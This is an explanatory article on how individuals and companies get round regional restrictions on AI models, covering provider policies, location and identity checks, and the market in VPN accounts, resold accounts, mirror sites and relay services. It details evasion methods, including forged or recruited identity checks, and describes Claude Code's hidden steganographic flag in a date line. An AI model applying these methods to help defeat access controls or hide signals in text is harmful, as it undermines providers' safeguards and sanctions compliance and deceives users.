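# How individuals and corporations get round regional restrictions on AI models

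## Which AI models are closed to which places, and who decides?

A regional restriction on an AI model is a rule that denies the service to people or organisations because of their location, ownership or nationality. The best-known American developers, OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini), each publish a list of the countries and territories they serve. China, Russia, Iran and North Korea are on none of these lists. People and companies from those countries still use the models, some through cheap technical workarounds and some through subsidiaries abroad.

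Providers, the companies that run AI models and sell access to them, can restrict access by region because they normally keep the models on their own machines. Users send requests over the internet and get answers back, so a provider can refuse any user. Nobody has that power over an open-weight model, because anyone can download its trained parameters and run it independently.

People usually use a provider's model through a chat window. Software uses it through an API (application programming interface), which lets companies build the model into their own products and send it requests in bulk. Every request comes with an IP address, a number that identifies the internet connection and roughly indicates its location. A VPN (virtual private network) routes a user's traffic through a server elsewhere, so the provider sees the server's address instead of the user's. An unsupported region is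 a country or territory that a provider leaves off its list of supported places. OpenAI lists only the places where its API is supported, and the API is closed everywhere else.

### Who closes the door

Most regional restrictions are the provider's own policy, and in law they are contract terms. Business customers who use Claude accept Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, which incorporate its Supported Regions Policy, and its consumer terms bind individual users to the same policy. Anthropic can suspend an account if it reasonably believes the customer is in breach, and it can ask business customers to verify their identity.

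The provider's government can also order a closure, as the US government did in June 2026 when it shut foreign nationals out of Anthropic's most advanced models. Anthropic's contract lets the company act faster than usual in such cases. It normally gives 30 days' notice before changing its terms or dropping a business customer for its own convenience. But a change that responds to new law takes effect as soon as Anthropic posts it, and the company can end a contract immediately if it reasonably believes the law prohibits it from serving the customer. The contract also forbids customers to pass access on to people, entities or countries under US sanctions.

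Finally, the user's own government can block a service. China blocks foreign services including ChatGPT with the Great Firewall, the state's system for filtering foreign internet traffic. OpenAI does not support China either, so someone in Shanghai who wants to use ChatGPT faces two barriers with unrelated reasons behind them: the Chinese state wants to control what its citizens read, and OpenAI does not want them as customers. A VPN can get past both at once, because it encrypts the traffic that crosses the firewall and then sends it to OpenAI from a server in another country. Chinese VPN use is therefore hard to treat as evidence about OpenAI's restriction alone.

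The mainland's internet filter does not cover Hong Kong, but OpenAI and Google both leave the city off their lists of supported places. Only OpenAI's own policy stops a Hong Kong resident from opening an OpenAI account.

### Location, ownership, nationality

Whoever sets the rule usually tests for location. In a 2025 help page, *I don't have a phone number from a supported location*, Anthropic required users of its chat service to be physically in a supported place and to have a phone number from one. In *ChatGPT and API services in unsupported countries and territories*, OpenAI says it also blocks customers who use a payment method from outside the supported countries, and warns account holders from supported countries that they may have trouble logging in while travelling through an unsupported one. A British tourist in Beijing can fail a location test, while a Russian who has moved to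 Georgia passes, provided she does not pay with a Russian card. Providers collect most of this information in the ordinary course of business. All of it is indirect, because an IP address belongs to a connection and a phone number to a contract with a telephone company, and neither shows where the person is.

An ownership test depends on who holds a company's shares, which location signals don't show. The Singapore office of a Chinese group has a genuine Singapore IP address, phone number and bank account. To find the parent company, the provider must check corporate registers and shareholder disclosures, or ask the customer and trust the answer.

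An internet connection doesn't reveal a user's nationality, and few company registers record it. To check nationality, the provider has to see a passport or another government document and confirm that the person presenting the document is its owner, which in practice means asking for a live photograph.

Anthropic's stated rules restrict access by location and ownership, not nationality, but how it applies them is less clear. In October 2026 Meduza, a Russian news outlet that publishes from exile, reported complaints from Claude users who said they had lost their accounts after showing a Russian passport in an identity check. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026) reported that some users who had shown Chinese passports said Anthropic had closed their accounts, while others said they could still use Claude. Anthropic did not publicly explain these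 decisions, and the users' reports do not establish a hidden nationality rule. Identity checks can follow a log-in from an unsupported region, so the company may have treated the passport as one more sign of where the user lived.

### The country lists in 2026

OpenAI's *Supported countries and territories*, as of May 2026, covers most of the world but omits mainland China, Hong Kong, Russia, Belarus, Iran, North Korea, Syria, Cuba, Venezuela and a few smaller places. Ukraine is listed "with certain exceptions", presumably the areas under Russian occupation. OpenAI threatens to block anyone who uses or offers access outside the listed places, so resellers are in breach along with their customers.

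Google's June 2026 list of places where its Gemini API is available includes even Antarctica and the uninhabited Heard Island. It omits most of the places that OpenAI's list omits, but it includes Venezuela and leaves out Myanmar and Afghanistan, both of which OpenAI serves.

The fullest public list of countries where Anthropic does not offer its models comes from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, in *美国公司禁止俄中等国公司使用Claude* ("US company bans firms from Russia, China and other countries from using Claude", 2026). It names eleven countries, including Yemen. Sputnik has a stake in the subject, but its list agrees with Meduza's on Russia and China.

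| Place | OpenAI API | Google Gemini API | Anthropic, by Sputnik's count |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, Russia, Belarus, Iran, North Korea, Syria, Cuba | closed | closed | closed |
| Venezuela | closed | open | closed |
| Afghanistan, Myanmar | open | closed | closed |
| Yemen | open | open | closed |

The three companies' lists have seven countries in common but differ on others. Since all three companies are subject to American law, the differences suggest that each company also makes its own judgement in marginal cases, based on the risk and how much a small market is worth to it.

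People in a country missing from one product's list may still be able to buy the same model through another channel. Google advises people outside its supported countries to try Gemini through Vertex AI, its cloud platform for businesses, which has its own terms. Anthropic's ban on Russian-controlled organisations, by contrast, extends to Claude models that they reach through cloud platforms, according to *Anthropic ужесточила правила доступа к Claude для компаний из России* (2026) ("Anthropic has tightened the rules on access to Claude for companies from Russia") in the Russian business daily Kommersant.

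### Why a place is missing

Sanctions explain why American providers exclude Cuba, Iran and North Korea. US law has for decades forbidden most trade with these countries, and a provider that sold subscriptions there would risk prosecution. China is under no such general embargo, and American companies sell many products there. The providers themselves decided to leave it off their lists of supported countries.

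Other gaps, unrelated to hostile states, came from disputes over data protection or from late launches. Italy's privacy regulator forced ChatGPT out of the country for some weeks in 2023. When Anthropic opened Claude's chat service to 95 countries that year, VentureBeat noted that Canada was not included. Google's chatbot Bard had not reached Canada either, though ChatGPT had. In continental Europe, the Claude website and app opened only on 14 May 2024, according to Data Phoenix, a newsletter on AI. The API had opened some months earlier, so a software company in Berlin could build on Claude before its employees could officially chat with it.

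Anthropic's list of supported countries left out Canada in 2023 and Russia in 2026. Canadians only had to wait, and Anthropic had little reason to care if some of them got round the restriction in the meantime. But a provider that excludes a country for security reasons has reason to look for people who get round the restriction.

### OpenAI's cut-off of July 2024

For a long time, providers did not check closely where their users were. OpenAI had never supported China, but Chinese developers built products on its API. In late June 2024, OpenAI emailed some of them to warn that from 9 July it would take additional steps to block API traffic from unsupported regions. Chinese model companies, including Alibaba and Baidu, quickly offered to move the affected developers to their own systems. Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, continued to serve eligible Chinese customers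 from data centres outside China.

OpenAI's list of countries was the same on 8 and 10 July. The company had begun to enforce a rule that it had previously mostly ignored, and it did so by blocking traffic from Chinese IP addresses, which are the easiest thing to check. The cut-off was a serious nuisance for a small developer in Hangzhou with a direct connection, but a large Chinese group with an office in Singapore could avoid it by sending requests from there.

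### Anthropic's ownership rule of September 2025

In *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (4 September 2025), Anthropic acknowledged that firms from restricted countries were still reaching its services, for instance through subsidiaries set up elsewhere. Location checks cannot catch these subsidiaries because they really are in supported countries. Anthropic therefore extended its ban to any organisation whose ownership puts it under the control of an unsupported jurisdiction, wherever it operates. This includes entities more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in unsupported regions.

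Whether a company "indirectly" owns enough of a firm to meet the threshold can depend on how the stakes are counted. Suppose a Beijing company owns 60 percent of a Dubai holding company, which owns 60 percent of a Singapore software firm. The Beijing company controls the Singapore firm because it controls the majority owner, but multiplying the stakes gives it only 36 percent, well under the threshold. Anthropic did not explain in the announcement which method it uses. The choice may not matter much, since the firm would probably fall under the broader wording about control either way, but an outsider would need to know the firm's whole ownership structure to apply the rule.

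Anthropic's main reason was that authoritarian governments can legally compel companies under their control to share data or cooperate with intelligence services. In Anthropic's view, such companies find it hard to refuse, wherever they operate and whatever their staff personally want. A subsidiary abroad might therefore use Claude to build something that ends up serving a foreign military. Anthropic also worried that these firms could use Claude to advance their own models through distillation (training one model on the outputs of a stronger one) and then compete with American and allied companies.

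The argument about compulsion is reasonable, but a 50 percent ownership threshold is a rough measure of how easily the Chinese authorities could compel a firm. The threshold misses a firm with a 30 percent Chinese shareholder and all its engineers in Shenzhen, which the authorities could easily compel. It catches a firm with a 55 percent Chinese shareholder even if that firm has no staff, servers or customers in China and would be much harder to compel. Anthropic's location rule would stop the engineers in Shenzhen, if it worked. The threshold's main advantage is that somebody with access to the records can check it.

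An executive told the Financial Times that the rule could reduce Anthropic's global revenue by the "low hundreds of millions of dollars", a figure repeated in Outlook Business' *Anthropic Bars Companies Majority-Owned by Chinese Entities from Buying its AI Services*. The executive also conceded that rivals might pick up some of the business. Anthropic's revenue was then running at a little over $5 billion a year, so the loss would have been a few percent. Anthropic probably already had some idea which of its customers were Chinese-owned, since it could hardly have estimated its sales to them otherwise.

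The Decoder, a German technology site, called this the first such policy at a major US AI company and noted that it also covered firms under Russian, Iranian and North Korean control. Dawn's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025) pointed out that companies inside those countries were already shut out of Anthropic's commercial services, so the change mainly affected their affiliates abroad.

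Many Russians first learned of the rule fourteen months later. On 8 October 2026 Anthropic announced a revised usage policy that would take effect on 12 November, and described most of the changes as clarifications in its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026). On the eve of that date, Telegram channels and Russian newspapers reported that Anthropic was about to cut off Claude access for employees of Russian companies, even those working abroad. Meduza's *Russian media outlets are reporting a ‘new’ Claude AI ban* (2026) compared the November version of the supported-regions page with the one from May and found them identical. Under both, Anthropic refuses people who are physically in an unsupported region, companies registered there and their employees anywhere in the world, and companies in which people or organisations from such a region hold a controlling stake. The rule about employees goes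 further than the 2025 announcement. A programmer in Belgrade who works for a Moscow bank is ineligible, but a Russian living there who works for a Serbian firm is not.

Many people thought the rule was new when it was at least six months old, which suggests that few of them had run into it before.

OpenAI set rules for intermediaries the same autumn. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026) reports that from 20 November OpenAI requires approval for third-party platforms that connect users directly to its models, and expects them to investigate suspected violations.

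On paper, Anthropic's rules on location and ownership cover both a student in Moscow with a VPN and the Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese conglomerate. The student has to disguise their location, which they can do from home. The subsidiary doesn't need to disguise its location, but its owners may be on public record, and it has contracts, auditors and a reputation to protect. The next question is whom each kind of rule stops in practice.

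## How does a provider tell where a user is?

A provider infers a user's location from their connection, phone number, bank card, computer settings, how they use the account and, in some cases, their passport. Most of what outsiders know about these checks concerns Claude, because Anthropic enforces its restrictions more aggressively than its rivals do. WIRED's *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic's Geolocation Restrictions* (2026) reported that people in China can generally keep a ChatGPT account active with a VPN, a foreign phone number and a foreign payment method. Claude users who take the same precautions often complain that Anthropic suspended them without warning.

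### The connection

A provider first checks the user's IP address, which arrives with every request. Regional registries assign addresses in blocks to telephone companies, hosting firms and universities, and commercial databases record who holds each block and where. Looking up an address takes a fraction of a second and usually gives the right country, but often the wrong city. This makes it harder to block only part of a country, as OpenAI seems to do in Ukraine, than to block all of it.

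If the IP address belongs to a VPN service, the user could be anywhere. In the acknowledgements of a 2026 article on the trade in Claude access, published in the newsletter ChinaTalk, Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab mentioned that a VPN was still enough to use Claude from mainland China without triggering an identity check.

Providers can partly counter this, because many of the same databases mark addresses that belong to data centres and known VPN services, and home connections rarely come from data centres. But plenty of honest customers also use such addresses, including employees whose firms send all their traffic through a company VPN. A provider that blocked every such address would lose those customers.

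In early October 2026, Claude users in Hong Kong and Russia reported losing access despite using VPNs. Cherkesova (2026), in *Anthropic усилила блокировки Claude* ("Anthropic has stepped up its blocking of Claude"), pointed out that Anthropic officially serves neither place, so it may just be enforcing its existing restrictions more strictly. Jin (2026), in *Anthropic массово блокирует аккаунты Claude за VPN* ("Anthropic is blocking Claude accounts en masse over VPNs"), noted that Anthropic had not announced a change of policy. Both reports rely on users' complaints, and according to EconoTimes, Anthropic still had not published a total for account closures six weeks later.

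The Chinese state's internet filter doesn't cover Hong Kong, so a resident who uses a VPN for Claude only needs to hide their location from Anthropic. If the Hong Kong complaints are accurate, Anthropic detected these users anyway, either because it recognised the VPN's addresses or because something else revealed their location.

### The phone number and the card

Anthropic requires a phone number from a supported country, but passing this check shows only that somebody could read a text message sent to that number at the time. A British SIM card keeps its British number if its owner moves to Minsk, and the person who read the message may not be the person who later uses the account.

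This check causes little trouble for most honest users, except those who have just moved. A Belarusian student who arrives in Warsaw is now in a supported country, but she has to buy a Polish SIM card before she can open an account.

A payment card is better evidence. Its first digits identify the bank that issued it, and therefore the country, and the bank has normally already checked the customer's identity. The billing address is less reliable. Banks in the United States, Britain and Canada can compare it with their records, but in much of the world nobody checks it, so the customer can enter any address.

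Even a genuine payment card only shows where the payer banks. Parents pay for their children's subscriptions and employers for their staff's, and a free account needs no card at all. Migrants have more trouble with the card than with the phone number, because opening a bank account in a new country can take weeks and requires papers they may not have yet.

Yuan Xinyue (2026), in *Claude封号简史* ("A brief history of Claude bans"), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, reported that Anthropic's payment page had started to offer UnionPay, the Chinese card network, and to accept China as a billing country. Anthropic still refused to serve anyone in China, and some Chinese users joked that it was luring them in for the slaughter. A more ordinary explanation is that a Chinese citizen living in London, for example, is allowed to use Claude and may well want to pay with a card from home. But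 if Anthropic accepts such cards, a Chinese card is no longer much evidence of where the customer lives.

### The computer's settings

A VPN changes the route that traffic takes but not the computer's time zone, system language or installed fonts. The time zone is especially useful to a provider because computers store its name as well as the hour. Software can therefore tell a laptop set to Shanghai from one set to Singapore, even though the two cities keep the same time. If a laptop set to Shanghai connects from a Los Angeles IP address, either the time zone or the address is misleading.

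A mismatch between the location of a user's IP address and the time zone on their computer doesn't tell the provider where the user is. A consultant from Shanghai who spends a week in Los Angeles without resetting her laptop's time zone produces the same mismatch as a programmer in Shanghai who connects through a VPN server in Los Angeles. The programmer can also remove the mismatch by changing the computer's time zone.

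In July 2026, Carlini reported in the Italian daily Il Sole 24 Ore (*Anthropic plugs the gaps in access to Claude to stop Beijing*) that Anthropic had stepped up its monitoring of time zones, connection methods and network configurations. One such check was already public because users had found it in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Claude Code runs on the user's own machine, where it can read files and execute commands, so it has access to far more than a website does.

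The Decoder's *Hidden code in Claude Code secretly flagged Chinese users* reports that Claude Code ran two checks when somebody had set it to reach Anthropic through an intermediary server. It checked whether the computer's clock was set to Shanghai or Urumqi, mainland China's two named time zones, and compared the intermediary's web address with a built-in list. 虎嗅网 (Huxiu) counted 147 entries on the list, among them Chinese technology companies, AI developers and relay services, which pool accounts and resell access to them. Claude Code then recorded the result in the line giving the day's date, which it sends with the user's requests, by changing the date's punctuation and replacing the apostrophe with one that looks almost identical. A person reading the line would not notice the changes, but Anthropic's servers could detect them. Hiding a message inside harmless text in this way is called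 steganography.

A Reddit user found the code at the end of June 2026 and traced it to a version released on 2 April, whose release notes did not mention it. Thariq Shihipar, an engineer on the Claude Code team, confirmed the code was real and called it "an experiment we launched in March" to stop unauthorised resellers and distillation. Shihipar said Anthropic had since introduced stronger protections and had been meaning to remove the code for a while. Anthropic removed it within days. By then, Alibaba had classed Claude Code as high-risk software (Stan, 2026, *Alibaba bans Claude Code over hidden Chinese user tracking*).

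The check took none of an honest user's time, but it damaged trust in the tool. A web developer known as Thereallo, who had also found the code, called it a "serious breach of user trust", according to Ars Technica (2026). The Reddit user also objected that a skilled opponent could easily get round it. That seems right, and it is a serious weakness in a measure aimed partly at AI laboratories, which employ many skilled programmers. A hidden check also works only until somebody finds it, which in this case took about three months.

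Anthropic doesn't seem to suspend everyone whose computer settings suggest they are in China. In October 2026 a member of the Chinese forum V2EX, whom Yuan quotes, claimed to take no precautions. By their account, their computer was set to Shanghai time and the Chinese language, and Claude's memory of past conversations recorded that they lived in mainland China, but all three of their accounts still worked.

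### How people use the account

Once an account is open, the provider can monitor when it is active, how much it sends, how many people seem to be using it at once and whether other accounts send suspiciously similar requests. These patterns are good at exposing organised operations. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) describes how the company linked one campaign to the Chinese developer MiniMax by using technical data attached to the requests and checking the timing against MiniMax's public product plans. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

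A single user's behavior reveals much less about their location. Somebody in Chengdu who wants help with a spreadsheet behaves much like somebody in Chicago, except in the hours they are active, which are weak evidence because many people in Chicago work nights.

Chinese users have come to believe that Anthropic infers a great deal from their working hours. China makes up for some public holidays by turning nearby weekend days into working days. The news site Leiphone's *独家丨AWS、微软中国迎来「Claude封号潮」* ("Exclusive: AWS and Microsoft China face a wave of Claude bans") reported that Anthropic had identified a Singapore account because it was busy on one such Sunday in September 2026. A whole office that worked on exactly these Sundays would stand out after a year or so, but one busy Sunday could equally mean a deadline, and Leiphone offered no evidence. A month later Yuan treated stories of holiday-related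 bans as internet jokes, which is probably the safer reading.

Leiphone's other claim is more plausible. Its informants described a sweep in which Anthropic closed accounts that intermediaries had opened in Africa and the Americas, if the actual users appeared to be in certain countries. Anthropic would need more than the accounts' paperwork to tell where those users were, and patterns of use are an obvious possible source of evidence.

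### Documents and faces

In April 2026 Anthropic began asking some Claude users to prove their identity. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* says the company is introducing verification for "a few use cases", and that users may be asked for it when they try to use certain capabilities, during routine integrity checks, or for other safety and legal reasons. EconoTimes lists log-ins from unsupported regions and unauthorised resale as triggers.

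The user needs a physical passport, driving licence or national identity card. Anthropic refuses scans, photographs of photographs and digital licences. It may also ask for a live selfie to compare with the picture on the document. Anthropic at first accepted a laptop's camera, but mentions only a phone in its later instructions. A person verifying for an organisation also has to give its legal name, address and registration number. An outside company, Persona Identities, collects and holds the images. Anthropic can view them when necessary, for instance to review an appeal, and says it does not train its models on them.

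A successful identity check establishes that a real person was in front of the camera, holding a genuine-looking document in their name. No other signal establishes this nearly as well. But a passport shows a user's nationality rather than where they are, and millions of Chinese and Russian citizens live in countries where Anthropic will sell to them. A driving licence or residence card is better evidence of location, since it usually shows where somebody lived when they got it.

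A user can still be banned after passing the check. An earlier version of Anthropic's page, which a reader saved on the text-comparison site Diffchecker, listed "Account creation from an unsupported location" among the reasons Anthropic might ban someone after verification. One user told EconoTimes that Anthropic approved them on 31 October 2026, reviewed them again on 12 November and then closed their account. It is hard to know from outside whether Anthropic did so because of the document or because of something else it found in the meantime. Osawa reported a similar uncertainty in April, in *Anthropic's ID Verification Imperils Chinese Founders*. A founder of a Beijing start-up had lost access to Claude Code in the week the checks began, and did not know whether the two were connected.

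The check takes a few minutes for an honest user with a passport at hand. It's harder for people whose only licence is on their phone, or whose passport is at an embassy awaiting a visa. Gadget Review's *Claude Users Could Be Forced to Verify With Government ID* pointed out that the check also produces a mathematical template of the user's face, which counts as biometric data. If that template leaks, the user can't change their face as they would a password.

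### Who reads the answer

All these signals concern the account, the device or the person who opened the account, so none shows who finally reads the output. An employee in Paris can pass every check and then email Claude's answer to a colleague in Moscow. Relay services pass on answers in this way on a large scale. As Qian explains, Anthropic sees the relay's IP address, not the customer's.

Users sometimes don't know that they are using a restricted model. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* reports that in September 2026 Anthropic accused Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, of silently passing its customers' requests to Claude and displaying the answers as Kimi's. According to Anthropic, Moonshot sent almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts in one ten-day period. That averages fewer than six requests per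 account per day, so each account would have looked ordinary on its own.

A provider can't tell from a connection who owns the organisation using it. Anthropic asks organisations for a registration number, which leads to an entry in a company register, but tracing the owners further may require records from a country whose register is closed to the public.

### How strict can a provider afford to be?

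Since no signal is conclusive, a provider has to decide how much suspicion is enough to suspend an account. Even a fairly accurate detector can wrongly flag more accounts than it correctly flags. Suppose a provider has 10 million accounts, 1 percent of them in unsupported regions, and its detector catches 90 percent of those but also flags 1 percent of the rest. It would correctly flag 90,000 accounts and wrongly flag 99,000.

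The detector correctly flags 90,000 accounts, but it also wrongly flags 1 percent of the 9.9 million honest users, which is 99,000 accounts. If the provider suspends every flagged account, fewer than half of the suspensions would be correct. This happens because honest users outnumber the others by 99 to 1, so even a small error rate among them produces many mistakes.

An obvious remedy is for the provider to suspend only the accounts that two detectors both flag. Suppose the second detector is exactly as good as the first. The result then depends on whether the two are wrong about the same people.

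| Rule (all figures invented) | Rightly suspended | Wrongly suspended | Share of suspensions that are right | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One detector | 90,000 | 99,000 | 48% | 10,000 |
| Two detectors, unrelated mistakes | 81,000 | 990 | 99% | 19,000 |
| Two detectors, half of the first one's mistakes repeated by the second | 81,000 | 49,500 | 62% | 19,000 |

The last row is probably more realistic. A Chinese engineer who has just moved to Toronto may have a Chinese phone, a Chinese card and a laptop on Shanghai time, and may connect through a VPN out of habit. She would look suspicious on nearly every check even though she is following the rules. Adding checks protects a user with one unusual result from being wrongly flagged, but it does little for her.

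It is hard to establish how often real providers misjudge where a user is. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, nearly eight times as many as in the previous six months by Yuan's count. Users filed 398,000 appeals, and 42,000 (11 percent) succeeded. In the second half of 2025, about 1,700 out of 52,000 (3 percent) had succeeded. These figures cover bans for every reason, including fraud and abuse. Yuan describes a user in China whose account Anthropic closed because its system took the user for a child. The rise in successful appeals may mean that Anthropic is making more mistakes, or that it is reviewing appeals more generously.

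The appeals don't measure the error rate either. Someone who runs a thousand fake accounts won't bother to appeal, and some honest users will switch to a competitor instead. Some successful appeals are presumably false. Yuan describes an appeal template that circulated on a Chinese forum in 2024, in which the user poses as an American on a business trip to China. The story was a sensible choice because a real American on such a trip would send Anthropic the same signals.

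Anthropic has published an error rate for a different task, detecting distillation. Yuan reports that the company's system, described in October 2026, has a false-positive rate below 0.1 percent. If a single location detector had that rate and the invented figures otherwise stayed the same, it would wrongly flag at most 9,900 accounts, and about nine in ten suspensions would be correct. But a location detector is unlikely to do as well, because distillation leaves evidence in the requests themselves and being in Hong Kong doesn't.

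The harm from each mistake varies a lot. In an unconfirmed post on the forum Hacker News, a user called Amir6 said Anthropic had emailed on 17 June 2026 citing "suspicious signals" that the account broke the rules on supported countries. Amir6, who claimed to have been a customer for more than two years, got the subscription fee and unused credits back but lost access to Claude. The damage to a business can be greater. In April 2026 Anthropic's automated safeguards mistakenly suspended more than 60 accounts at Belo, an Argentine financial technology firm, and cut its employees off from data and processes they relied on, according to the OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Wrongly Suspends Fintech Firm's Accounts, Disrupting Operations* (2026). Those suspensions had nothing to do with location, but a faulty location check would have done the same harm.

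This is a good reason to use identity checks selectively. In the invented example, the provider could ask all 189,000 flagged users for a document instead of suspending them. Most of the 99,000 honest ones would lose a few minutes and keep their accounts, although the engineer in Toronto would have only a Chinese passport to show. A provider can also be stricter where it has more reason to suspect users. If 30 percent of the accounts behind some group of VPN addresses were in unsupported regions, and the original detector performed as well there as elsewhere, about 97 percent of its flags would be right. Two users who behave identically could then be treated differently because of who else uses their VPN addresses. This may partly explain why Chinese users find Anthropic's suspensions so erratic.

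Even when a suspension is correct, the provider loses a customer, often a paying one. Anthropic told prospective investors in October 2026 that customers who broke its rules had brought in an estimated 5 to 7 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of the year, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026). Yuan puts that at $1.65 billion to $2.31 billion. The estimate covers every kind of violation, and Anthropic did not say how much of the money came from unsupported regions. The company warned that stricter enforcement could slow its growth.

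## How do individuals get round a regional block, and what do they pay?

People in unsupported regions can open an account through a VPN, buy an account someone else has opened, or pay a relay service to pass their requests to the provider. Opening an account tends to cost a little more than a legitimate subscription. Relay services do more of the work for the customer but often charge far less than the official price. Most published prices come from China.

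### Opening an account from behind a VPN

A user who opens their own account needs a VPN, a phone number from a supported country and a foreign payment card. They then pay the provider's normal price. Claude Pro, Anthropic's basic paid plan, cost $20 a month in 2025. With Claude, they still risk a sudden suspension.

The extras needed to get round a block are fairly cheap. For *How to Use Banned US Models in China*, Qian looked at listings on Taobao, the country's largest online marketplace, in spring 2025. An official Claude Pro account with a VPN included cost 199 yuan ($27) a month. The $7 above the subscription price had to cover the VPN, the foreign phone number, the foreign payment and the seller's profit. Someone who already had a VPN would presumably have paid less by setting up the account themselves, if they could get a foreign card.

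### Buying an account

Many people don't have a foreign card or don't want the trouble, so they buy a ready-made account. One set of listings in Qian's survey showed 27 different prices for Claude, depending on how long the access lasted (from one to sixty days), the model version, and whether the buyer got an official account or only access to a "mirror site".

A mirror site is a reseller's copy of the chat page. The customer opens it in a normal browser without a VPN, and the site passes their messages on to Claude. In spring 2025, Claude Pro access through a mirror site cost 65 yuan ($9) a month, less than half the official price. Resellers can sell shared access more cheaply than private accounts because three customers paying $9 each more than cover one $20 subscription.

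Selling access was an established business. The most popular Claude seller had more than 50,000 transactions, and reviews suggested that many buyers were computing students. Many sellers had previously topped up game accounts or helped people get round other regional restrictions, and one shop that offered Gemini had been on Taobao for 14 years. Taobao censored listings for ChatGPT much more heavily than those for Claude. Sellers got round this by pretending to sell books about ChatGPT for a few yuan and agreeing the real price in a private chat, until those listings were censored too in April 2025.

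By July 2026, less technical users were still buying ready-made Claude accounts on the Chinese marketplaces Taobao and Xianyu, according to Chongluadao (2026), a Vietnamese anti-fraud site that retold WIRED's reporting. Anthropic constantly finds and closes such accounts, so they mainly suit people who want to try Claude briefly or use it occasionally. Sellers on the messaging service Telegram offered subscriptions to Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini.

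The seller of an account may also still control the phone number or email address behind it, and could use that to take the account back after being paid. If Anthropic asks for an identity document and a live photograph, the buyer won't match the name on the account.

### Paying a relay service

A relay service, which Chinese developers call a transfer station, runs a server in a supported country and holds a pool of accounts with the provider. The customer's software sends each request to the relay, which forwards it through one of those accounts and returns the answer. The customer doesn't need a VPN, a foreign phone number or a foreign card, and can pay in yuan through WeChat or Alipay. Legitimate resellers in the West use much the same technology, but they have agreements with the providers and charge standard rates.

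Relays appeal most to people who use the models for work. *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic’s Geolocation Restrictions* describes them as a more reliable option for start-ups and other professional users. Engineers at several Chinese technology companies told WIRED that they preferred Claude to Chinese models for writing code.

Providers bill API use by the token, a fragment of text usually a little shorter than a word. Relays generally quote their prices relative to the provider's. Qian found in both 2025 and 2026 that 1 yuan (about 14 US cents) commonly bought usage officially priced at $1, a discount of roughly 86 percent. She puts the usual discount at 70 to 90 percent and mentions prices as low as 5 percent of the official one.

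The going rate was about the same in both years, although Anthropic had introduced its ownership rule and identity checks in between. But a relay's "dollar" could have bought less in the later year if the relay had started to serve a worse model or count more tokens.

Some unofficial services offer hardly any discount. In December 2025, three popular ones charged 71, 100 and 109 percent of the official price for OpenAI's GPT-5, according to *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026). Customers of the most expensive service were paying extra for access, as they would for a Taobao account with a VPN.

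| What the customer buys | Date | Unofficial price | Official price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Pro account with VPN, one month (Qian) | Spring 2025 | 199 yuan ($27) | $20 |
| Claude Pro through a mirror site, one month (Qian) | Spring 2025 | 65 yuan ($9) | $20 |
| $1 of official API usage through a typical relay (Qian) | 2025 and 2026 | about 1 yuan ($0.14) | $1 |
| $1 of official GPT-5 usage at three popular services (Zhang and colleagues) | December 2025 | $0.71, $1.00 and $1.09 | $1 |

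### Who does what in the relay trade

A customer deals only with the relay operator, but the operator depends on several other businesses. Qian's 2026 article describes merchants who register or acquire accounts in bulk, services that supply foreign phone numbers for the sign-up text message, and payment card dealers. More technical suppliers study the provider's software to learn when its detection methods have changed.

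Identity checks have created work for other suppliers. Some use AI to forge documents or faces. Qian heard in informal conversations with people who know the trade that others send agents to poorer countries in Africa and Latin America to recruit people who will take the check in person. A similar black market formed earlier around Worldcoin, a cryptocurrency project that scans people's irises to prove they are human. Dealers sold scans of people in Cambodia and Kenya for less than $30. Someone who sells their face this way risks a stranger later using it to open a bank account.

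The relay operator buys accounts from these suppliers, runs the server, takes the customers' money and replaces accounts as the provider closes them. Its customers include individual programmers, companies, developers who build the model into their own apps, and smaller resellers who buy access wholesale. Chinese AI developers also use relays for distillation, according to a joint advisory from three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), but they are a small part of the clientele.

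Relay operators make little effort to hide. The Information's *How China's Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market* reports that six of the roughly 30 tenants in one ordinary Beijing office building were selling access to Claude and other models, according to an occupant. *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (Feldman, 2026) describes resellers advertising on Taobao, Telegram and GitHub, a site where programmers share code. China requires AI services to register with the authorities, but most relays don't, and the small ones usually go unpunished.

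The trade has become specialised, as the sponsors of one relay program show. The program, which is free on GitHub, manages customers, bills them separately and turns flat-rate subscriptions into something that works like an API. Markovic (2026), in *80,000 relay servers help users in China*, reports that the program's page lists 26 commercial sponsors. Fifteen sell access through relays, two sell accounts, and seven sell "residential proxies", which route traffic through home internet connections because providers are suspicious of data-centre addresses.

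This division of labour makes the trade hard to shut down one relay at a time. If Anthropic closes a relay's accounts, the operator can buy more. If the operator goes out of business, suppliers still have accounts to sell, and customers only need to point their software at a different relay. A newcomer can download the software, rent a server and buy a batch of accounts without knowing how to forge a document or get past a phone check. According to Qian, a new relay can be running within hours of a ban.

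### How can a relay undercut the provider?

To stay in business, a relay that resells API access for 14 cents on the dollar has to pay much less than the official price, deliver less than it promises, or make money from its customers in some other way.

Free credit is one cheap source of usage. Anthropic has given new API accounts $5 in credit, and account merchants register accounts in bulk to collect it. If a relay charges 1 yuan per dollar of credit, the $5 sells for only 5 yuan, about 70 cents, so the merchant can profit only if each account costs less than that to create, including the phone number. An identity check that required recruiting someone to show their face would probably make this unprofitable.

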